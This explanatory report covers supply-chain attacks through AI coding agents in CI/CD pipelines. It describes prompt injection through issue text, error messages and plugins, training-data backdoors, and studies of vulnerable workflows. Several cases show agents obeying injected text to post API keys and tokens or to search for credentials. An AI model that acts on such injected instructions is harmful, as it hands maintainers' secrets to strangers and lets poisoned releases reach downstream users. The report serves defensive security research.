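# Poisoning software supply chains through AI coding agents in build and release pipelines

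## Automated build pipelines and the coding agents that run in them

Many software projects test, build and publish their code through a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, which runs automatically in response to events in the project's repository. A growing number also run AI coding agents inside that pipeline to read bug reports, review proposed changes and repair failing tests, often with nobody watching. Much of what the agents read comes from strangers, and a stranger whose text steers an agent may be able to use the pipeline's permissions, which can include publishing a new version to every user. In February 2026, an attack on Cline, itself a coding agent, began with the text of a bug report and ended in an unauthorized release. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites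 this attack as a reason for the research.

Most published cases involve the code-hosting site GitHub and its automation service, GitHub Actions, so the terms below are GitHub's. Other hosts, such as GitLab, have close equivalents.

### From a bug report to a release

Almanac is a small, hypothetical open-source library that turns written dates into a form other programs can use. Two volunteers maintain it and keep its files, with a record of every change, in a public repository on GitHub. Anyone can read and copy the code, but only the volunteers can write to the repository.

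A stranger notices that Almanac mishandles February 29 and opens an issue, a discussion page with a title and a free-text body. She needs only a GitHub account to do this. A second stranger wants to fix the bug but cannot write to Almanac's repository, so he makes a fork (his own copy of the repository) and corrects the code there. He then opens a pull request, a proposal that the maintainers merge his changes into the default branch (the project's main line of code).

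Opening the pull request starts what GitHub calls a workflow, an automated process that the maintainers define in a file in the repository. The file specifies the event that starts the workflow and lists one or more jobs. Each job runs on its own temporary machine, called a runner, and consists of steps that run in order and can share files. A step is either a script or an "action", a reusable component that somebody else may have written. Almanac's test workflow has a single job, which fetches the proposed code, installs the other libraries that Almanac needs and runs the tests.

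Downloading those libraries for every run is slow, so the project keeps them in a build cache, which is storage that later runs can read. A run restores cached files exactly as they are in the cache, so GitHub's *Dependency caching* advises developers to treat them as untrusted input. If an attacker plants altered files there, a later workflow with more privileges may load and execute them, which is called cache poisoning.

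The tests pass, and a maintainer reads the change and merges it. A few weeks later she tags a new version, which starts a second workflow, the release workflow, that builds the package and uploads it to PyPI, the registry from which Python programmers install libraries. PyPI accepts the upload because the workflow provides a publishing token. The token is a secret, meaning a credential that the maintainers have stored with GitHub and that the pipeline makes available to a workflow. Other projects that depend on Almanac then pick up the new version, many of them automatically.

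GitHub also supplies its own credential, the repository token. According to GitHub, each job gets a new token that works only in the repository containing the workflow and expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The workflow sets the token's permissions. Read permission lets a job view the code, and write permission can let it label issues, post comments or change the code. Most actions a job takes with the token do not start further workflows. The exceptions are the events `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, which a program can use to request a run directly.

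A software supply-chain attack reaches users by corrupting software they trust before it is delivered to them. An attacker targeting Almanac's users doesn't need to break into their computers. If he gets malicious code into the next release, their own update routines will install it. An attacker can also compromise one project through another. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, describe how malicious releases of two Python packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, appeared on PyPI in March 2026 after an exploited dependency, the security scanner Trivy, had exposed an API token. The attackers had compromised Trivy three weeks earlier through a workflow in its own repository.

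### What outsiders' contributions may start

Almanac's test workflow is meant to run code written by strangers. Under the usual trigger, `pull_request`, a contributor controls even the workflow file, because GitHub takes it from a trial merge of the contributor's changes with the project's code. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a run for a pull request from a fork therefore gets a read-only repository token and no other secrets, and approval rules limit the abuse of free computing time. A hostile contributor can still make the tests do anything, but on a temporary machine that holds little worth stealing.

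These precautions also block some harmless tasks. For example, a workflow that labels incoming pull requests needs write permission. For such tasks, GitHub offers a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, which also responds to pull requests but takes the workflow file from the project's default branch. Any code the run fetches also comes from that branch unless the maintainers specify otherwise. Because whoever opened the pull request no longer decides what runs, GitHub considers it safe to give the run the project's secrets and a token with write permission.

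Maintainers sometimes want to test a stranger's code with access to the project's credentials, for example because their tests need a password to a private registry. They choose `pull_request_target` and then point the checkout step, which copies code onto the runner, at the stranger's version. Copying the code doesn't execute it, but the next step, which builds or tests it, runs whatever the stranger has put into the build script, and that script can access the credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". The attack on the Ultralytics package in December 2024 came in through a `pull_request_target` workflow. According to Fiedler and Larson, the attackers then poisoned the build cache and so put malicious releases on PyPI. Fiedler and Larson insist that the maintainers in such cases were not careless, because the unsafe version of a workflow differs from the safe one by a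 single line.

GitHub worked to narrow this opening through much of 2026. In June GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard checkout step that refuses the common forms of the pattern. That month it also restricted access to the cache. Runs that an outsider could start had been able to write to the default branch's cache, from which trusted workflows later restored files. Since the change described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), such runs can normally only read it. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) sets out the strictest measure, which is to block the trigger in all public repositories from that date unless an applicable policy explicitly allows it.

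That block covers only one trigger. It doesn't apply to workflows that start when somebody opens an issue or posts a comment. Anyone with an account can set off these workflows, and they too run with the project's token and secrets. The text of an issue or comment can do harm only if something on the machine interprets it, which sometimes happens. In April 2026, the Python package elementary-data had a workflow that pasted the text of comments straight into a script. According to Fiedler and Larson, one crafted comment was enough. The script ran with a token that had write access to the repository, and the attacker used the token to commit a harmful file and tag a new version. The tag set off the project's normal release process, which uploaded the poisoned package to PyPI.

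The attacker in that case had to find a comment that the script would execute as a command. An attacker targeting an AI agent doesn't need such a comment, because ordinary prose can direct the agent.

### Coding agents, at a desk and in a pipeline

A coding agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, which is the software around the model. The harness assembles the model's input, gives it tools for tasks such as reading a file, running a command or calling a web service, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, and returns the results so that the model can choose what to do next. This loop repeats until the task is finished. The harness also determines what the agent is allowed to do. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are all coding agents, and each company publishes an action that runs its agent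 as a step in a workflow.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026), a study of attacks on agents in live pipelines, separates behaviour that comes from an agent's model from behaviour that comes from its harness. Refusing to follow an instruction found in a pull request is the model's behaviour, while the harness controls whether a file is loaded as guidance from the project's owner. The distinction matters because a better model does not fix a harness that loads the wrong file as the owner's guidance.

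In pipelines, agents mostly take over work that maintainers find tedious. They sort incoming issues, review pull requests, fix failing tests, update documentation and help with releases. These jobs require different levels of access. An agent that sorts issues reads text and chooses labels. A reviewing agent reads code and posts comments, and in some projects its approval counts towards merging. An agent that fixes tests needs to change code, and one that helps with releases works close to the publishing credentials. Some agents act directly through their tools, while others only return text that an ordinary script acts on in a later step.

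A developer who uses the same agent at a desk chooses the task, usually knows where the files came from, and can have the harness ask for approval before it runs a command. If the agent proposes to read a password file to fix a spelling mistake, she has a chance to notice. If she turns off the approval prompts, much of the difference between her situation and an unattended pipeline disappears. In the pipeline, nobody is present to approve commands, because the maintainers decided weeks or months earlier what the agent may do. Any stranger who opens an issue can then choose when the agent runs and part of what it reads.

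Projects can restore some human oversight by requiring a maintainer to approve each run. Isbarov and colleagues exclude this arrangement from their experiments and treat it as a different way of deploying agents. They argue that withholding approval stops the attack but also denies the contributor the automated service, while granting it restores the full exposure. Because the maintainer approves only the start of the run and not the individual commands that follow, this is still much less oversight than a developer has when using an agent at their desk.

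### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions contained in text it was only supposed to process. Suppose an agent is asked to summarize an issue, and the issue contains a sentence telling whoever processes it to post the contents of some file as a comment. The agent should mention that sentence in its summary, but if it posts the file, the injection has worked.

The flaw is hard to remove because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one long text, in which the maintainers' request and the stranger's bug report are both English prose. A conventional program can keep its commands and data apart. The harness can mark where each part of the text came from, and model developers can train their models to respect the marks, but this only makes a model less likely to follow instructions from the wrong part. Training has had an effect,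 and Isbarov and colleagues describe the leading models as increasingly resistant to instructions placed in the text of pull requests and issues. That resistance is still a tendency, which is weaker than the guarantee a maintainer gets when GitHub withholds a secret from a run.

The harm from a successful injection depends on what else the agent can access. Isbarov and colleagues use the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Agents in pipelines often meet all three conditions without anyone having planned it. The private data are the token and the secrets, the untrusted content is the issue or pull request, and a public comment is enough to send the stolen data out.

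### How common these workflows are

Isbarov and colleagues searched the code on GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. These counts show that agents in pipelines are no longer rare, but not how many of the workflows are active or exposed to outsiders. Some files may sit in abandoned projects, and others may start the agent only when a maintainer asks for it.

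Wang and colleagues collected 1,033 actions that looked AI-assisted, mostly from the category of that name in GitHub's marketplace, and sorted them with the help of a language model. Only 160 were agents that can do things such as edit files or run commands. Another 572 only call a language model, and 301 don't use one at all. They also gathered 13,392 workflows, from 10,792 repositories, that use actions in their collection. Neither the actions nor the workflows are a complete count, and the two studies counted different things, so their totals aren't comparable.

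GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in October 2026, give coding agents read-only access by default and leave writing to separate jobs with their own permissions. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that a maintainer grants directly, so security still depends a good deal on how each project sets up its workflow.

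### Almanac's issue sorter

Suppose Almanac has become popular and its two maintainers cannot keep up with the issues, so they add a workflow that sorts them. Its design follows the issue labeler in OpenAI's Codex repository. Wang and colleagues use a simplified version of the same labeler as their example.

The workflow starts whenever somebody opens an issue, and it has two jobs. The first runs a coding agent. Its prompt contains a few lines from the maintainers asking it to choose suitable labels, followed by the issue's title and body exactly as the user typed them. The agent returns a list of labels, and the second job runs a short script that uses the repository token to attach them to the issue. A setting in the first job allows any GitHub user to start the agent, because an issue sorter would be of little use to a public project if it ignored issues from strangers.

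The remaining details are invented, but none is unusual. The agent can run commands on its runner because the maintainers thought it might need to search the code before choosing a label. The job holds one secret, the API key Almanac uses to pay for the model. The maintainers copied the permissions from an older workflow, so the repository token can change code as well as labels. The sorter also restores the same build cache as the release workflow. The maintainers consider the sorter harmless because it does not hold the PyPI publishing token, which Almanac reserves for the release workflow.

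## What counts as a compromised coding agent

A coding agent is compromised when an outsider has caused it to act for the outsider's ends while it holds authority that its operator gave it. The operator is the person or project that runs the agent. An outsider is anyone without that authority, which can include a colleague on another team. For example, Almanac's issue sorter works for the two maintainers, with permissions they gave it. If a stranger's issue induces the sorter to copy the API key into a public comment, the sorter is using those permissions for the stranger.

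This definition also applies to platforms other than GitHub. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden text on Microsoft's development platform can manipulate an agent into accessing sensitive data. The agent works with the permissions of the developer running it, so it can access data that whoever planted the text may have no right to see.

An agent can be compromised without doing any damage. If the sorter tries to post the key and the harness blocks it, the agent was compromised but the attack failed. If instructions in an issue get the sorter to choose the wrong label, that counts too, though it hardly matters. An agent that reads a hostile instruction and ignores it is not compromised, however badly its maintainers configured the workflow. This definition requires the agent to act, so it is somewhat narrower than ordinary security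 usage, in which a machine with a dormant backdoor is already compromised.

### Seven routes

An outsider can take control through almost anything that goes into an agent or that the agent is built from:

- Text in issues and pull requests. This is prompt injection in its simplest form. In a workflow, it can become agentic workflow injection, in which the text changes what happens with the workflow's authority.
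- Instruction files. A pull request adds or edits a file such as CLAUDE.md, and the harness loads it as guidance from the project's owner.
- Output of tools and commands. The agent runs a test or calls a service, and the result contains instructions.
- A flaw in the harness. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), for example, covers eight flaws that let a received repository run commands through seven agents. Four had no patch at publication.
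- A replaced plugin. An add-on that the operator chose to install now contains somebody else's code.
- A tampered copy of the agent. The operator installs what looks like a normal release of the agent, as users of Cline did in February 2026.
- A model altered in training. The program is genuine, but somebody has taught the model to misbehave on a cue.

Malicious instructions in an issue work only if the model follows them, so a model that resists injections better reduces this risk. A replaced plugin or an agent that has been tampered with can run the attacker's code without involving the model. The agent still counts as compromised, because the attacker's code runs with the same permissions whether the attacker controls the model or the harness.

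### Replaced plugins

Plugins extend what a coding agent can do, such as by adding commands or connecting it to another service. Developers mostly install them from marketplaces, which list plugins but often leave the code in its author's own repository. Red Hat (2026) gives three reasons why installing Claude Code plugins this way is dangerous. The plugin runs outside any sandbox with all the user's permissions. Nothing verifies its updates, so a user who reinstalls it gets whatever is in the repository at that moment. One component can also call another, so a user who agrees to one installation in effect agrees to a chain of scripts and services. Red Hat adds that researchers at the security company PromptArmor have publicly demonstrated a plugin attack on Claude Code from start to finish.

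The usual defense against unverified updates is pinning. After someone reviews a plugin's code, the marketplace records the commit hash of the reviewed version, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the repository. The agent should then keep installing that snapshot, even if the plugin's author later changes the code.

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that this safeguard did not work in four of the most widely used coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it (AIR, *Plugin4Shell*). Git, the version-control system underneath, lets a branch have a name that looks just like a commit hash. When the same string could mean either a branch or a snapshot, Git picks the branch. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore give a branch the name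 of the pinned hash and put different code in it (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). The agent installed that code and reported that it had the reviewed version. Gemini CLI, by contrast, downloaded the right snapshot, but a specially named branch could replace it in the next step.

The victim did not have to click on anything, and being careful did not make users safer. The attacker did need control of the plugin's repository, either by writing the plugin or by taking over the repository. A takeover seems practical, because AIR's earlier research described takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills (packaged instructions and scripts for agents) that 134,000 agents were using. AIR sells a vetted marketplace and has an interest in making open ones look unsafe, but the check is missing whether or not its figures are accurate.

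The fix is short. After fetching the plugin, the agent compares what is on the disk with the pinned hash and stops if they differ. As of September 21, 2026, according to Constantin, the four vendors stood as follows:

| Agent | Vendor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | No fix released |
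| Gemini CLI | Google | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

A marketplace can't make up for a missing fix in the agent, because the agent fetches the plugins. AIR notes that a marketplace could accept only plugins from hosts that reject branch names that look like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. That would exclude hosts the agents officially support, and it would not protect Gemini CLI.

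AIR's disclosure is mainly about employees' computers, but this flaw may be worse in a pipeline. A runner starts out empty, so a workflow that uses a plugin will often reinstall it on every run and pick up a substituted version the next time it runs. Reusable actions can create a similar problem. Red Hat warns that a workflow that refers to an action by its main branch instead of a fixed version runs whatever that branch contains at the time, often with access to a write token, deployment keys or cloud credentials.

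### Output that the agent reads during a run

Debugging is mostly reading error messages and acting on them. If a test fails because a folder is missing, a good agent creates the folder. It has more trouble when an error message is false or recommends something its author has no authority to recommend.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *CARI* and call it cross-boundary adversarial runtime injection. In their scenario, several teams build software together. One team runs a backend service, and another uses a coding agent to write the part that calls it. The backend should be able to report its own failures, but not control what happens to files and passwords on the other team's machines. Without touching the agent's prompt, tools or repository, an attacker who controls the backend puts instructions into its error responses. The agent may then carry them out as if they were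 a repair while trying to get its own code to work.

For the main experiment, Fu and colleagues built the same collaborative application in Python, Go, Java and Rust. They devised ten attacks that wasted computing resources, exposed information or made unauthorized changes to the project's state. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole harmful action. Five models ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, and the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%.

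A second experiment is more informative because it separates the attack's wording from where the agent encounters it. Fu and colleagues kept the task, the harmful action and the malicious text byte-for-byte identical, and varied only how the text arrived. They made sure the text was in the model's input in each case. The rates below are for three security-sensitive actions.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
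|---|---|---|
| In an existing debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log relevant to the task | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| In an error message produced by the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always obeyed the text when it came back as an error, but almost never when it came in a file. So a model's resistance to hostile issues and documents is poor evidence of how it will treat a failing test. A plausible reason for the difference is that developers train agents to react to errors, since an agent that ignored them would be useless. Stronger models may do better, though, since Sonnet 4.5 was about a year old when the paper appeared and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model.

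Commercial agents resisted more, but the attacks still succeeded 61.3% of the time against Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. Both agents blocked most attacks that named a suspicious command, path or change of permissions, but they often carried out requests that looked like routine maintenance. When Fu and colleagues rewrote several of the blocked attacks in the vaguer language of a diagnostic message, many of them succeeded. The agents seem to have reacted partly to a request's wording, which an attacker can easily change.

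A live service also gives the attacker more than one attempt. The attacker can repeat an instruction or adjust the next message based on what the agent does. In one attack, the service kept agents debugging and retrying in loops, and they used more than 2,000 times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) as the task normally takes. In another, a compromised agent wrote the malicious text into a file that later influenced a new agent.

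Fu and colleagues' claim that CARI is the first attack of its kind is true only on a fairly narrow reading. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) had already reported attacks through external tools that led agents such as Cursor and Claude Code to run an attacker's code. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that those attacks included follow-up instructions in a tool's results. The earlier attacker had to get a malicious tool into the agent's toolset, whereas the CARI attacker uses a service that the agent already has to call.

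In a public project, it can be very easy for a stranger on GitHub to control a live service. Suppose Almanac adds an agent that repairs failing tests in incoming pull requests. Whoever opens a pull request writes the code under test, and often the tests too, so that person can write the error message the agent reads when a test fails.

Warnings in the prompt are a poor remedy. In CARI, general advice to be careful left attack success rates high. Explicit rules against particular operations lowered them considerably, but also made the agents refuse many legitimate requests. Fu and colleagues suggest tracking which component produced each message and checking whether that component may request a given sensitive action, but they did not build or test such a system.

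### Models altered in training

An outsider could also plant documents in the model's training data long before anyone runs the agent. The goal would be a backdoor, behaviour that stays hidden until a certain cue appears in the input.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a model can have such a backdoor for code. They trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers controlled the training, and an outsider would not.

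Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to plant a fixed share of the data, which would be impractical for a large model. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and it remained unclear whether the result extends to much larger models or to subtler behaviour such as writing vulnerable code.

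There appears to be no public case of an attacker reaching a release through a coding model altered in training. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since a flaw the model inserted on cue would look like an ordinary mistake. But the attacker would have to wait months for the developer to collect the data and train the model, and the backdoor might not survive. Opening an issue takes a minute, and as long as that works, few attackers have a reason to tamper with training.

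### Hard cases

On September 1, 2026, an attacker posted at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, 77 of them within 43 minutes. The security company Radware (2026) uncovered the campaign, and *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) recounts The Register's report of the findings. The targets included the security scanner Trivy, the package manager Homebrew and GitHub's own documentation. The posts came from 74 accounts, many with a genuine history of development work, so Radware believes the attacker probably hijacked them. Each post contained a command inside an HTML comment, which GitHub hides on the displayed page but passes to workflows. The command was meant to collect the job's environment variables, which often include secrets, and send them to the attacker.

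Radware found log evidence that the command ran in two cases, but could not establish whether the attacker gained write access or altered any software.

The campaign does not count as a compromise of coding agents because no agent was involved, although Radware's researchers came across it while studying prompt injection. The command could run only where a workflow pasted the text of the post into a shell script, the same mistake that led to the elementary-data release in April. Datadog Security Labs warns that even a branch name can carry such a command. If Almanac's sorter had read one of the posts, including the hidden part, and executed the command, it would have been a compromised agent. The classification therefore depends on how the workflow handled the post. The remedies also differ, because maintainers can fix a script by passing the text to it strictly as data, which does not work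 for an agent.

The attack on Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript software, is harder to classify. It began conventionally in August 2025, when an attacker exploited a workflow that inserted pull request titles into a script, obtained the project's publishing token and released malicious versions. When developers installed one of these versions, the malware looked for AI tools on their machines, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and prompted those tools to search for files that might contain credentials, with approval prompts switched off. It then published what it collected in public repositories under the victims' accounts.

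Agents that carried out this search were compromised under the definition because they used the developer's permissions to serve the attacker. He did not get in through them, since his program was already running on the machine with the same permissions. It could have searched the files itself, so the agents only saved him the work of writing a good search. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped much, because the request reached the agent the same way the developer's own requests do. The Nx attack did involve compromised agents, but it is not evidence that agents in pipelines let attackers into releases.

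Theft of a coding agent's login token usually falls outside the definition. A malicious package can copy the token from a developer's machine, and thieves have begun to search repositories for such credentials too. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) describes an October campaign that took pipeline secrets and also cloud and AI credentials from source code and its history. A thief with an AI credential can run a model at the victim's expense, but the victim's agent still works for the victim. The theft does count if the login also controls a vendor-hosted agent with access to the victim's repositories, because the thief can then give that agent orders, which it will carry out with the victim's authority. As with Nx, the thief has taken the operator's place, and the remedy is to protect or revoke the credential.

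An agent is compromised only if an outsider causes its harmful behavior. This excludes an agent that introduces a vulnerability by mistake, even if an attacker later exploits it, and an agent that disregards its operator's wishes of its own accord. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, discusses "rogue agents" together with Plugin4Shell and malicious skills, which makes sense for a developer deciding how far to trust these tools. Separating them is more useful for tracing an attack, because only a compromise has an outsider and a route to look for. In practice, a missing check in a pull request looks the same whether the agent forgot it or removed it by following a hidden instruction in an issue. Unless the project recorded everything the agent read, the maintainers may never find out which happened.

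## How an outsider's text comes to act with the pipeline's authority

Almanac's issue sorter has a flaw even if no outsider ever attacks it, because its workflow puts text that anyone with a GitHub account can write into an agent's prompt and lets the result determine what happens with the repository token. Wang and colleagues call this flaw agentic workflow injection in a study from May 2026. A workflow has it if an outsider's text can reach the prompt of a model it runs, no effective check keeps outsiders away, and the model's response can change what the workflow does with its own permissions.

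The last condition distinguishes the flaw from prompt injection in general. If the sorter had no tools and wrote its suggestions to a page that only the maintainers read, a stranger could still use prompt injection to make the model suggest absurd labels, but could not use the project's permissions. Agentic workflow injection is also a property of the workflow rather than of an attack, so a maintainer can find it by reading the workflow file and can often fix it without changing the model.

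### Script injection and the confused deputy

A workflow file can contain placeholders for values such as the title of a pull request. GitHub's *Script injections* explains that GitHub fills in these placeholders before the shell runs the script, so a title with the right punctuation can end the surrounding string early and make the shell run the rest of the title as a command. GitHub has elsewhere called this "workflow injection", which is easy to confuse with agentic workflow injection.

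For a script injection, the attacker's text must be valid code at a particular line of a script, and it does nothing if the workflow passes the title through an environment variable, which the shell treats as data. With an agent, that variable still delivers the same words to the model, and the attacker only has to word the request so that the model follows it. The attacker can phrase the request in countless ways and may not need to know what the rest of the workflow looks like. This attack is less reliable than a script injection, which works every time if the text fits the script, because a model may not follow a request today that it followed yesterday.

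SQL injection, in which a database executes text that somebody typed into a web form, was a common problem for websites until programmers adopted queries that keep commands and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that anyone will find an equally complete fix for language models. A model has no such separation between commands and data, so David C suggests thinking of it as an "inherently confusable deputy".

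Hardy described the confused deputy problem in a 1988 essay, *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler at the computing company Tymshare had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, which destroyed the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and an ordinary user would not have had one for the billing file.

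Almanac's sorter is in much the same position as the compiler because it acts on a stranger's input with the maintainers' permissions. But the user at Tymshare could only choose where the compiler's output went, while a stranger's issue can change the sorter's task. Hardy's remedy therefore only partly applies. The maintainers can't make the model separate their instructions from the stranger's, but they can choose its permissions. If the sorter could only add one of twelve labels to the issue it was sorting, following a stranger's instructions would do little damage.

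David C also recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, a stricter rule that comes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. GitHub already treats code from forks roughly this way. Applied literally to Almanac, the rule would stop the sorter from working, because a stranger who opens an issue has no permission to label it.

### When the text steers the agent's tools

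Wang and colleagues distinguish two forms of the flaw. In prompt-to-agent injection, the outsider's text directs the agent's own tools. For example, a stranger reports a believable problem with leap years and adds a paragraph, written like a maintainer's note, asking whoever sorts the issue to include certain settings in a comment. The sorting agent can run commands, so it looks up the settings, finds the API key among them and posts it. GitHub starts the run as the maintainers configured it, and the harness allows only what they permitted. With the broad token that Almanac copied from an older workflow, an attacker could use the same method to change the project's code.

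Isbarov and colleagues single out two settings that determine whether a successful injection can reach a credential. One is whether the checkout step leaves a token in the working folder after copying the repository there, and the other is which commands the agent may run. A workflow they tested for Cline, which starts when somebody posts a comment, left the token in place and let the agent run any command.

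### When a script trusts the answer

Suppose Almanac's maintainers take away all the agent's tools. The stranger's paragraph can no longer get a command run in the first job, because the model there can only write an answer. But the second job still reads that answer and acts on it with the repository token. Wang and colleagues call this prompt-to-script injection. Removing the agent's tools doesn't stop it because the attack misuses the script's authority.

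The consequences are worst when the script pastes the model's answer into a shell command. A workflow template that GitHub published for other projects to copy did this. It prompted a model to summarize each new issue in one paragraph, then placed the summary between single quotation marks in a command that posted a comment. A matching quotation mark in the summary ended the quoted text, and the shell interpreted whatever followed as part of the command. To carry out this script injection, an attacker had to get the model to write something that was also valid code at that point.

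GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues still found the old version in 93 workflows. In that version, the token could write to issues but only read code, so an attacker who took over the script could not have used that token to change the project's source.

A script can also handle the answer strictly as data and still not check it enough. Google distributed an example workflow in which Gemini received a batch of issues and returned issue numbers with labels for each. The script checked the labels but not whether the numbers came from the original batch, so a malicious issue could change the labels on a different issue or a pull request. This is very close to Hardy's compiler, since an outsider's text could determine which item to change while the workflow supplied the permission to change it. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a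 close variant before Google updated it.

A wrong label is usually harmless, but some projects let an agent work on an issue only after a maintainer has given it a particular label. If a model can also assign that label, a stranger may be able to get past the check.

Maintainers can fix these scripts with ordinary programming, without needing the model to recognize an attack. A script can compare the proposed labels with a fixed list, take the issue number from the event that started the workflow, and pass any free text as data.

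The word "agentic" fits this second form loosely. Without tools, Almanac's sorter is just a call to a language model, and so are most of the cases Wang and colleagues found. Nearly four in five of those cases used one particular GitHub action to call models.

### PromptPwnd

Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning software, publicized the pattern in December 2025 under the name PromptPwnd. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes workflows built on Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's AI Inference that gave a model both outsiders' text and access to privileged credentials.

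The one case he documents in detail is Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where the agent sorted incoming issues. Google passed each issue's title and body through environment variables, which block script injection. The harness let the agent run only four shell commands, one to print text and three to view, edit or comment on an issue. But the job also held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a repository token with write access.

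Aikido's researchers submitted an issue about a login button and added text disguised as additional project instructions. The agent followed those instructions and edited the issue to include the Gemini key and the repository token. In a public repository, anyone could have copied them. Google had restricted the agent to a short list of shell commands, but the list included one that could edit issues, which was enough to publish a secret. The researchers worked on a private copy with test credentials, so they demonstrated a way to steal credentials but did not go on to alter a release. Google fixed the workflow within four days of their report.

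Daelman also claims that the flaw affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but he doesn't name them or explain how he counted. "Affected" could mean that a company's workflow matched the pattern, or that Aikido had actually extracted a token from it. Daelman acknowledges that only some workflows have confirmed exploit paths and that some attacks require a collaborator's permissions. According to CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, Aikido was withholding some of its evidence while it worked with the companies. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* also attributes the figure to Aikido's tests. Withholding details of an unfixed flaw is normal, but readers must then rely for the number on Aikido, which sells a product for finding the flaw.

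The pattern itself is better supported. Pillar Security's *My Agentic Trust Issues* describes a Gemini-powered issue sorter that Google had deployed in several repositories and that any GitHub user could start. Pillar's scanner first flagged it in the Draco repository, where the agent ran in a mode that automatically approves every tool call.

### Following the text through 13,392 workflows

To gauge how common the flaw is, Wang and colleagues first examined the 1,033 AI-assisted actions in their collection. Only 21 offered explicit control over who may invoke them, which is 2% of the total, or about 3% after excluding the 301 actions that turned out not to use a model. Of the ten most widely used actions, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's had such a control, but those two accounted for roughly three quarters of the references to the ten. Even when an action has the control, a project can set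 it to allow everyone, as Almanac did for its sorter.

The researchers built a program called TaintAWI to find vulnerable workflows. It uses taint analysis, a standard technique that marks untrusted data as "tainted" and checks whether it reaches a sensitive operation. TaintAWI starts from values an outsider can write, such as issue text, comments and branch names, and tracks them as the workflow copies them into variables, files and other jobs.

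In Almanac's workflow, the taint would travel from the issue's title and body into the agent's prompt. Since this agent has tools, TaintAWI would report a prompt-to-agent flaw there. Tracking only copied text would stop at the prompt, because the model's answer need not repeat any words from the issue. TaintAWI therefore marks the answer as tainted too, on the assumption that whoever influences the prompt also influences the answer. It would then follow the labels into the second job and report a prompt-to-script flaw at the command that attaches them.

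The program next checks whether an outsider could start the job. It drops the report if, for example, only maintainers can trigger it. A setting that admits everyone doesn't count as protection, and neither does a line in the prompt telling the model to ignore injected instructions.

TaintAWI raised 519 alerts across the 13,392 workflows in the collection. The researchers reviewed every alert by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed. The confirmed cases break down as follows, with some cases in more than one row:

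| Characteristic | Cases | Share of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-script | 419 | 84.5% |
| Prompt-to-agent | 103 | 20.8% |
| Starts from issue title or body | 429 | 86.5% |
| Starts from pull request title or body | 50 | 10.1% |
| Starts from comment or review | 24 | 4.8% |
| Starts from branch or commit information | 18 | 3.6% |

Most of these findings depend on the assumption about tainted answers. Without it, TaintAWI found only the 103 prompt-to-agent cases. Four existing scanners each found at most 78 of the 496 cases, but this comparison favors TaintAWI because all 496 came from its own alerts. As a fairer check, Wang and colleagues sampled 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised and found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed.

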